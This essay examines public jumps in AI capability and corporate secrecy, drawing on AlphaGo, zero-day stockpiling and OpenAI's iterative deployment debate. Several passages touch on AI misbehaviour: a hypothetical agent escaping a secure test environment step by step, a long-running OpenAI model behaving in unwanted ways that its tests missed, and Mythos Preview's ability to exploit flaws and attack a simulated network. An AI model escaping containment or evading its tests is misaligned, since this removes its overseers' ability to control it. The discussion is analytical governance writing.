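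Additional hardware accounts for only a third of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone when measured from the version with two GPUs. With only one GPU, AlphaGo would have lost 79% of its lead and been about one dan better than Crazy Stone, which is what Bostrom's trend predicted for a single year. But adding a second GPU restored 557 points, which suggests that the one-GPU version was badly held up, with 40 parallel searches waiting for a single chip. The comparison with Crazy Stone is rough because it had five seconds per move, while the versions of AlphaGo with fewer GPUs had two. The much-discussed huge machine added 250 points, or about one dan, with 22 times as many GPUs.

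Crazy Stone's programmer could not have closed the gap with AlphaGo by buying GPUs, because Crazy Stone had no neural network to run on them. DeepMind ran each rival on the best hardware that program supported. GPUs were no secret and had been on sale for years, but AlphaGo's developers needed a suitable method before they could use them to play Go well. This is a small example of the hardware overhang described earlier.

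New hardware can change a trend without any new ideas. AI Impacts found that chess programs had improved very regularly except in 2008, when they jumped by about four years' progress. It attributed part of that jump to new hardware in the contest.

Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's later progress. Master was clearly stronger than the version that beat Lee, yet it ran on a single machine with a tenth of the computation. Okun (2017) reported this in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, based on a talk by David Silver, the project's lead researcher. DeepMind had trained Master's networks on games that earlier versions of AlphaGo had played against themselves, and in little more than a year, better training had more than made up for the reduction in hardware.

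### Misjudging the match with Lee

After 27 January, everyone knew that a program had beaten a professional, how it worked and how it had played. Many Go professionals studied the five formal games and concluded that AlphaGo would lose to Lee. Lee said it had reached the top of the amateur level and that he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting, two of the best Chinese players, thought it was just short of professional strength, while Shi Yue, another leading player, thought it was already a professional-level player. Schaeffer compared it to a child prodigy who lacked experience. By the eve of the match, Lee was less sure that he would win 5–0, but few professionals were prepared for him to lose the first three games.

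Their view of the October program may well have been right, but it was five months out of date, and DeepMind had kept working. In the same talk in May 2017, Silver disclosed that the version that beat Lee could give the version that beat Fan a three-stone handicap. If Lee was right that he could have given the October program one or two stones, AlphaGo had gone from one or two stones behind him to one or two ahead. Silver warned that handicaps between programs don't translate directly into handicaps against people, and Lee's win in the fourth game shows that he was not hopelessly outclassed. Even so, a three-stone gain represented about three years of progress at the rate Bostrom had described, and the public learned the figure fourteen months after the match.

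Secrecy mattered most for AlphaGo's current strength. The *Nature* paper was unusually open and detailed about DeepMind's methods, and anyone could replay the games, but the paper described an old version, so readers had no up-to-date measure of how well AlphaGo played. A sentence in February about the three stones would have been more useful to Lee than the whole paper, and it would have revealed almost nothing to rival developers.

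Some people did much better with the same information. Just before the match, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two websites that pool public forecasts, gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance of winning. These figures had been fairly steady since early February. The forecasters probably knew less about Go than Lee did, but they may have given more weight to how fast the program was improving and to DeepMind being confident enough to put up a million-dollar prize.

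Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that very capable AI could arrive suddenly, later remembered the best forecasters giving AlphaGo only about a 20% chance. When others pointed to the higher published figures, he replied that he had meant a select group with strong track records, not everyone who used the sites. The difference matters because he had cited the forecasters' failure as evidence that AI progress is hard to foresee. On the published figures, the crowd correctly leaned toward AlphaGo once the Fan match was known. The January announcement seems to have surprised the crowd more than the March result did.

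### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't depend on the forecasts, is that gradual progress in ideas can produce a sudden rise in capability. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his observation that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". People can point to forerunners for nearly every component, but those forerunners would not form a smooth line on a graph of how well programs played. He concludes more generally that a system with nineteen of the twenty necessary ideas may have far less than 95% of the ability of a system with all twenty.

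The measurements partly support him. The size of a discontinuity, as defined earlier, depends on the previous rate of progress, which is unclear for Go. AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 961 points on one machine and 1,211 on many, or about 4.2 and 5.3 dan. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, that is a jump of four to five years, well below the ten that AI Impacts would call moderate. But progress had slowed. The program Zen reached 5 dan on a popular Go server in 2011, according to the reference article *Computer Go*, and the best ranks that Silver and colleagues list for Zen and Crazy Stone are both 6 dan. If programs gained only one dan in those four years, AlphaGo was 17 to 21 years ahead of the trend. Ranks come in whole numbers, so the true gain could have been nearly two dan or close to none, and four years is too short to settle which rate was normal.

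The versions that followed make AlphaGo's progress look more like a permanent change of pace than a one-off jump. According to Silver's figures, the version that beat Fan could give the best earlier programs four stones, the version that beat Lee was three stones stronger, and Master was three stones stronger than that. The last six stones took less than fifteen months. Progress did not return to the old rate of about one dan a year while DeepMind was working on the problem. Brundage's explanation fits this pattern well, since a large company had started to spend heavily on a problem that hobbyists and small academic groups had previously worked on.

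Others have also objected that nobody stood to earn much money from a strong Go program. With a large market, they argue, companies would have built better programs earlier and progress would have been smoother. Language models do have such a market, so on this view AlphaGo is a poor guide to them. Issawiki also attributes to the economist Robin Hanson the point that a leap in one narrow skill, such as Go, is weak evidence about a system that must do many things well.

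These disputes are about Go programs as the public saw them. Issawiki asks whether DeepMind's own staff saw a jump, how many designs they had tried and how good the second-best one was. The published record gives only hints. The project began around 2014, and one pass through the training described in the paper took about a month on 50 GPUs: three weeks for the policy network, a day of self-play to improve it, and a week for the value network. A month is short enough that a large gain could have appeared suddenly inside the company, but the team could equally have made many small gains during the project.

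How much openness could have reduced the surprise depends on how quickly AlphaGo improved. If DeepMind had announced the Fan match on 10 October, the public would have had the same shock three and a half months earlier. To spread the shock out, DeepMind would have needed to publish AlphaGo's rating regularly while the program was still weaker than Fan. DeepMind was already running internal tournaments, so it could have done this with little extra work and without mentioning value networks. But if most of the improvement came in one month, even monthly ratings would have shown a leap. Regular ratings would have been more useful in the six weeks between the announcement on 27 January and the match with Lee, when the public knew that AlphaGo existed but many Go professionals badly misjudged how strong it had become.

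## Stockpiled software flaws as an analogy

Unlike DeepMind's silence about AlphaGo, which put nobody in danger, a government's secrecy about a software flaw puts the public at risk, because anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against them. Officials and security researchers have argued for years about when to keep such flaws secret, and they have some data on how long the secrets last. AI developers that hold back dangerous capabilities face a similar choice, although nobody can patch a training method the way a vendor can patch software.

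### Using a flaw or reporting it

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider steal data or take control of a computer. A zero-day is one of these flaws that the software's developers don't know about. The name refers to the number of days they have known about it. Installing updates doesn't protect against a zero-day, because no update fixes it yet. Criminals, armed forces and intelligence agencies all look for zero-days, and some companies buy and sell them.

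A government that finds a software flaw can tell the software's maker, which can then write a fix, or patch. The patch protects everyone who installs it, including foreign targets that the government's spies would like to watch. The government can instead keep the flaw secret for its own use, but this leaves its own citizens exposed if somebody else finds it.

The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the competing interests of different agencies). The Obama administration set up the process, but the White House first explained it publicly in November 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017). The charter published the same day as that explanation, the US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), directs agencies to disclose new flaws unless they can show an overriding interest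 in using them.

An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a review board with members from ten departments and agencies, including State, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The NSA runs the secretariat. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that disagrees with the result can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year.

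The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police, and considers whether they could get the same result another way. It also considers relations with industry and other governments. The charter has no formula for combining these factors. Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can limit what the government may disclose.

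Researchers outside government commonly use coordinated disclosure. As Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, often through a programme that pays for valid reports, and waits a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline gives the maker time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, because the finder can publish even if the maker doesn't respond. China has stricter rules. Since 2021, companies there have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details until a fix is available.

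### How long a secret flaw lasts

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to justify if nobody else is likely to find it. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got rare access to relevant data from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 of the group's exploits from 2002 to 2016.

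The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws they used became public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpiled flaws in a typical year, under 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last, but they had too few cases to rule out that such a feature exists.

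The 5.76% figure probably understates the risk of stockpiling. If flaws had a constant risk of becoming public, an average life of 6.9 years would imply a risk of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5% a year. Part of the difference may be because 5.76% is the median of yearly rates that varied widely.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from a larger and more public source. They used records of serious flaws reported to software makers, and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same one.

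| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low, because the project kept poor records of duplicate reports. Heartbleed, its best-known flaw, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other. The project's records credit only one of them.

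Herr and colleagues had first published a higher range of 15 to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Later that month, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged mistakes, including apparent duplicates in Chrome that came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The original abstract had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the American government might account for up to a third of zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues removed that calculation from the revised paper because nobody outside government knows what its stockpile contains.

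The remaining gap between the two studies comes largely from the kinds of flaws they examined. RAND's group selected flaws that would be useful in an attack. The reports to software makers cover a wider range, including flaws that several people may find by running the same automatic testing tool. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws turned up more than once, compared with 28.1% of those in the next most severe category.

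Both studies also miss some rediscoveries. Finders have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so the duplicates Herr and colleagues could count were mostly reported before the patch. RAND could count only flaws that became public. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry most about adversaries who find the same flaw and also keep it secret. Those rediscoveries would not appear in any public record.

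People in the exploit trade also disagree with RAND. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that exploits last about a year on average and three at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). This may not contradict RAND's study, because the exploits that RAND's group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. At least two parties know about a flaw once it has been sold, and perhaps many more do.

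On either study's figures, most secret flaws stay secret for at least a year. Many AI methods seem to stay secret for less time than that, if the earlier estimate of six to eighteen months is right. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws may be very hard to find, or so numerous that two searchers seldom find the same one. If they are numerous, patching one does little good, because an attacker can find another. Something similar may be true of AI, where a rival can often catch up by a different method.

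### The leak behind WannaCry

Theft can expose a stockpile of flaws much faster than rediscovery can. If an agency holds 50 flaws, outsiders would find about three of them in a year at RAND's rate, but a thief could copy all 50 in an afternoon.

In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking secret NSA attack tools. According to Dark Reading (2017), the leaks led to the calls for openness that preceded the new charter. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, demanded payment and spread between computers by itself. NotPetya, another destructive program that year, also spread through a Windows flaw, according to the security company Flashpoint (2017).

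That spring, a capability the NSA had kept to itself became available to everyone in a day, even though the agency's tools had not suddenly improved. Critics of secrecy fear the same kind of public jump from AI companies. The patch was two months old when WannaCry appeared, but many users had not installed it. They would have had more time to do so if Microsoft had known about the flaw sooner.

Nobody could have predicted this from low rediscovery rates. Herr and colleagues report that, of five serious flaws in the leak, only one had already been found in other attackers' hands and patched. They warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody knows how much of the NSA's stock the leak contained. Under the American process, officials consider how likely an adversary is to discover a flaw or learn of it some other way, and after 2017 the second possibility was hard to ignore.

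### Where the analogy fails

| | Software flaw | Hidden AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | A mistake in someone else's program | A training method or an unreleased model |
| The holder | An intelligence agency, a criminal or an exploit seller | The developer |
| Rediscovery | Someone else finds the same flaw | A rival finds the method, or another that works as well |
| The patch | An update from the software's maker | None |
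| The deadline | Often 90 days after a private report | None, unless a law or policy sets one |

The analogy is close enough to be useful because in both cases the holder gains from a secret that could hurt other people, and the risk depends on how soon someone else will find or steal it. An American agency that wants to keep a flaw secret must make its case to departments that would suffer if the flaw got out, but an AI company can usually decide alone. A similar board for unreleased models could at least include people with no stake in the company's success.

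But the argument for reporting flaws depends on the patch. If someone tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, Microsoft can fix it, and once users have installed the update, publishing the details poses little danger. There is no equivalent patch for a training method. A developer that explains its method to another company gives that company the capability, and publishing the method gives it to everyone permanently. The success of coordinated disclosure is therefore not a reason to publish AI methods.

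A secret method is also less likely than a zero-day to be revealed by use. Every attack with a zero-day risks exposing the flaw, because the victim may notice and tell the software's maker, whereas a company can train and sell one model after another without giving its method away. Stealing a model also does more lasting damage than stealing an exploit, because the model keeps working while the exploit loses much of its value as people install the patch.

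Even so, other people can sometimes fix the weaknesses that a dangerous capability could exploit. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, its developer can keep the model private and report the flaws to the companies that can patch them, even though there is no equivalent company or patch for the model itself.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. According to Mosk, Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The ability came from improvements in how the model reasoned about code and worked without supervision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, although it succeeded in only three of ten attempts and the network had no active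 defenders.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that selected organisations would get access to the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and some had already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the aim is to give defenders a head start. This closely resembles the "adaptation buffer" that AI Frontiers had proposed the year before.

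The programme began with about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more partners (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. Throughout, the public has known roughly what Mythos Preview could do without knowing how Anthropic trained it.

Mosk's study, published in November, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the effects. It compares 13 large American organisations that had early access (12 from the launch and IBM from May) with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. Mosk counted the flaws in each organisation's products that became public each month between October 2025 and September 2026. The comparison works if the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without early access,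 and Mosk found no significant difference in their trends before early access began.

Disclosures by the companies with access rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese companies, or about 36 extra flaws per company per month. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose even more, to about two and a half times their previous number. Many of the flaws were new finds rather than old reports being cleared out. The average company with access went from publishing about four flaws a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32, and the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

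The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Relative to 26 large companies outside China that initially lacked access, disclosures rose by only about 40%. That estimate is less certain, and it covers only the first two months because some of those companies may have joined in June. Still, 120% probably overstates what the model adds at a company that could otherwise use the best public American models.

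Attackers do not seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures, although each one tells them about a weakness. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of these companies' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, mostly because these companies were publishing many more flaws that nobody exploited. The number of exploited flaws hardly changed. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and has no evidence yet that defenders found flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

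Early access to Mythos also affected independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws and did not get the model. After the launch, those who had worked only on the selected companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. They kept working but moved to products whose owners didn't have Mythos, which spread some of the benefit. Chinese and Russian companies got no direct access. Mosk compares the policy to an export control imposed by a private company.

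### More flaws than anyone can fix

A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. On 22 May Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 organisations. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the 10,000 came from a larger group of partners, and disclosures sped up later.

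Open-source software had the most visible backlog. By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the projects had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

Five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings. It counted 202 fixed and 245 withdrawn, and found that only 9.8% of findings had reached the software's maintainers. Its figures imply a total of about 26,000 findings, of which more than 23,000 had not reached a maintainer. Someone still has to check these, and some will turn out to be false alarms.

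Mosk, by contrast, found no slowdown in repairs. Companies with access to the model fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on flaws from outside researchers, at least about as quickly as before. Even before they had the model, though, they fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days. The two findings are compatible. Mosk could measure only flaws that someone had fixed and published, and the companies in the study have large security teams, whereas many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

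In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches and complained that Anthropic had released too little data for outsiders to judge its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Mosk cites an American government test on which Mythos scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But that test measures how well a model exploits flaws, so it doesn't settle whether Mythos was better at finding them. Schneier's complaint about the data is harder to answer, because publishing details of unfixed flaws helps attackers.

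The unreported findings are also a stockpile, even though Anthropic intends to get them fixed. A thief who copied the list could publish it, as the Shadow Brokers did with the flaws they stole, and most of the flaws would have no patch. Rediscovery is also likely to be faster than in 2017, because people who search the same code with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws.

Defenders may have only months before attackers can run similar models. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models with downloadable weights performed about as well on hacking tests as American models released four to seven months earlier. If Mythos Preview's lead lasted that long, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between August and November 2026. VulnCheck's five-month review falls near the start of that period, when more than nine tenths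 of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer.

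## The argument for gradual release

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by giving only them access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that society is usually safer if it can use each new system early. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successively stronger systems so that the company and society can learn from each. This policy is the best-known alternative to developing AI in secret and releasing it all at once.

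### Three premises and what they assume

OpenAI set out its reasons in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. They amount to three premises, each of which depends on an assumption:

1. A gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulation. This assumes that people notice what each system can do and have enough time before the next one.
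2. Experience with each system teaches its developer how to make the next one safe. This assumes that the next system resembles the current one in the ways that matter for safety.
3. Building advanced AI early leaves less unused computing power for a later system to exploit. This assumes that the world would accumulate the hardware anyway.

OpenAI wanted to avoid situations in which a developer has only one chance to get things right. It observed that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without real systems to learn from. It also said many of its people thought AGI would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly. They thought an early start made slow improvement more likely because less of a "compute overhang" would have built up.

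The first two premises are still OpenAI policy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, and that this takes time. He extended the policy to include what he calls resilience, such as using new models to secure open-source software. Neither *Our principles* nor OpenAI's main safety statement of 2025 includes the overhang argument.

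### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

That 2025 statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, gave the policy a more theoretical basis by contrasting two ways AGI might arrive. In a discontinuous world, AI systems solve toy problems until one can suddenly transform the world. Developers can learn little about that system from earlier ones, so they can only practice for it by treating each weak system with more caution than its abilities seem to warrant. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI used to hold the first view and now holds the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". As The Decoder noted in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the second view also suits the company's commercial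 strategy.

Even if a company's technology improves gradually, the public sees continuous progress only if the company keeps releasing something close to its best system.

OpenAI has sometimes doubted that AI would improve smoothly throughout. In 2023 it thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that the final stages would probably go quickly even if the transition began slowly. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI's own research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They made building an automated researcher one of the company's three main goals, but also called for an international body that could slow development when society needed to catch up.

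### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI cited its own GPT-2, a language model from February 2019, as an example of excessive caution. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs but often lapsed into gibberish in longer texts. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, so it withheld the full model and the source code, released a smaller version, and let a few news outlets try a demo. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model months later.

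In 2025 OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief in a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, whose review of Go forecasts appears above, had been closely involved in planning the release and later led policy research at the company. He said nobody had based the decision on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which Brundage considered iterative deployment in all but name. He worried that OpenAI's new account would shift the burden of proof, so that people inside the company who raised concerns would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acted.

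Altman's 2026 account partly supports both sides. He still called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. The second point supports Brundage's history of the policy more than it supports OpenAI's own contrast between two worlds.

OpenAI's caution could have been right even though GPT-2 proved harmless. As Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the whole model immediately, when nobody knew what would happen, and a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose there had been a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm, and that the harm would have been a hundred times as bad as the delay. The expected harm from releasing immediately would then have been five times the harm from waiting, so waiting would have been the right decision, even though it would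 have looked unnecessary afterwards nineteen times out of twenty.

GPT-2 also shows that a company can hold back a model without keeping it secret. Months before people could download the full model, they knew roughly what it could do, so its release revealed little.

### What a release reveals

When a company releases a model, anyone with an account can test what it can do, but they learn almost nothing about how the company built it. Iterative deployment therefore discloses capabilities, as OpenAI intended. In a footnote to the 2023 statement, OpenAI said it had been wrong to think it should release everything and now aimed to share access to its systems and their benefits safely, though it still saw huge benefits in society understanding what was happening. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size, which would let officials learn about a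 system before its release.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, commented on a draft of that statement at Altman's request. He put less value on sharing information. He thought well-informed people could already learn from public sources that a small group of engineers was about to gamble with everyone's future. He favoured developers saying openly that they were keeping their research secret because the world wouldn't use it wisely.

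People also learn from a release only about the abilities they try to use. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense". According to OpenAI, most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search when systems could already beat the smartest people in some intellectual competitions. This counts against the first premise, because after three years of iterative deployment OpenAI thought most people had not noticed what its systems could do.

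### Small steps at full speed

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that society adjusts better to gradual change but denied that OpenAI was offering it. He argued that a company that wanted gradual change would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander granted that OpenAI was gradual only in that it didn't do a lot of research in secret and then release it all at once.

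That is the sense that matters for public jumps, so his concession was important. Frequent releases let people notice the change earlier, but they don't slow progress down. If a regulator needs a year to write a rule, at the current pace time horizons will have grown tenfold by the time it takes effect, whether the company has released six models or one.

Releases can also speed up progress. Alexander wrote that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because the research and money behind them bring dangerous systems closer. A year before he wrote, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence around 2043. By early 2023 they expected it in 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT set off a race to spend on AI, and that this effect had little to do with whether progress is continuous.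 OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment in its 2023 statement.

Whether an early release gives society more time to prepare depends on how much it speeds up the development of dangerous systems. If the release gives society one more year of experience with AI but brings dangerous systems forward by two years, society has a year less to prepare than if the company had waited. If it brings them forward by only three months, society gains nine months.

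Alexander also suggested two replies that OpenAI might make, though he had not asked the company and was guessing from debates he had heard. One is that a responsible developer should build up a lead now and use it to slow down later. If it is two years ahead of careless rivals, slowing down can give safety researchers two extra years, which are more useful just before dangerous systems arrive than while systems are still too weak to do much harm. The other reply is that AI will probably do something frightening before it does anything catastrophic, and if that happens early enough, governments and researchers will have years to respond.

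He doubted both plans. OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months, so it had no lasting lead to use. The safety researchers he had spoken to already had more than enough to study. Both plans also require that companies now racing become cautious later, and that governments react sensibly to a crisis.

### Whether lessons carry over

The second premise fails if something important about safety changes abruptly between one system and the next, which can happen even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose an AI agent can break out of a secure test environment only by completing 20 steps without a mistake. If successive models complete each step 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, their chances of escaping are about 1%, 12%, 36% and 82%. A developer who tested the first model a few dozen times might see no escapes, and would learn little about how to contain the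 fourth.

Mowshowitz calls such shifts phase changes. He thinks several OpenAI models since GPT-3 may already have brought them, and he expects the most important of these changes to come when existing safeguards stop working. He supports releasing models step by step for now, as long as the company also uses what it learns to decide when to stop. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

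Soares was more pessimistic. He didn't expect experience with weak systems to prevent the problems that developers would have only one chance to solve, and he expected sharp changes whatever release policy a company chose. The argument for gradual release seemed to him a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on more capable AI. He thought developers could learn from existing systems by studying how they worked inside, and that if capability research halted, there would still be many years of useful safety work to do.

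OpenAI conceded part of this in 2025, when it wrote that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A case OpenAI described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports both sides. A model built to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had missed. The tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so some lessons had not carried over. But OpenAI discovered the problem by letting staff use the model, as the second premise recommends, and it then paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring.

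### Hardware that would have piled up anyway

The third premise requires the supply of computing power to grow whether or not anyone develops advanced AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of computation the same money buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. If developers stopped for five years and then spent the same sum on a training run as before, they would get 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times as much computation. If they had continued, they would have used each improvement in chips as it came, so there would be no such jump.

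But developers who carry on also attract investment. If their early successes lead investors to triple the training budget every year, computation grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year, or about 1,300-fold over the five years. That is 243 times the growth that chips alone would have provided. Early development avoids the 5.4-fold jump, but computation rises far more over the same period. In this example, most of the hardware exists only because people were developing AI, and starting later would have left much less of it unused.

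OpenAI's own spending is therefore in tension with the argument. In his 2026 principles, Altman defends "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a way to make AI cheap enough for everyone. Chips already running a strong model aren't unused, but they still add to the overhang, because they could run a much better algorithm soon after someone discovered it, and more chips would mean a bigger jump. A better defence of the spending is that money can accumulate too. Investors who had ignored AI for five years might spend a great deal as soon as it looked promising. New data centres would still take time to build, though, and other people could see them going up.

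Alexander reconstructed a version of the argument that is more about algorithms than chips. If people do a lot of research now, they will find the easy improvements, and further progress will depend on computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. If they do little, an advanced AI could find those improvements itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed. This version is more persuasive, but it supports early research without requiring early release. It also assumes that the improvements spread. A company that keeps them secret removes the overhang only for itself, and its rivals, or a thief, could still improve suddenly by learning them.

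### When the strongest models stay inside

Each premise depends on the public having access to something close to the best existing system. If companies privately hold models far more powerful than their public ones, as insiders told Mills in November 2026, the public is adapting to systems that have fallen behind the frontier.

Secret progress most weakens the premise about time to adapt. Suppose lawmakers need a year to write a rule, and a company releases each model six months after finishing it. The newest model lawmakers can see when they start is already six months old, so when the rule takes effect, the company's best system is 18 months ahead of that model. At the current pace, that is five doublings, or a factor of 32. Without the release delay, the gap would be 12 months, or a factor of 10.

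The premise about lessons holds up better, because staff can learn from a model that the public never sees. OpenAI said its experience with the long-running model had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although it had deployed the model only for limited internal use. In 2023 OpenAI had meant the policy to teach society as well. The public did learn something in this case, but from OpenAI's own account of the failures, which the company could have withheld.

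Internal models also use a company's chips, so they prevent a hardware overhang. But the company instead accumulates an overhang of unreleased models, which can reach the public even faster.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that when a model became too risky to release normally, it might limit access to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. In June 2026 it did the first, giving GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before anyone else. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Such a release lets a few organisations adapt early and lets everyone else know that a stronger model exists.

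### Slowing down in 2026

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Soares found this too vague to understand and asked Altman to spell it out. OpenAI's actions three years later made it more concrete.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in early August 2026 that it would slow the development of a model called Astra until it had adequate safeguards, because of the model's hacking abilities. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. OpenAI explained that the risks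 of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Postponing a release does not by itself reduce those risks.

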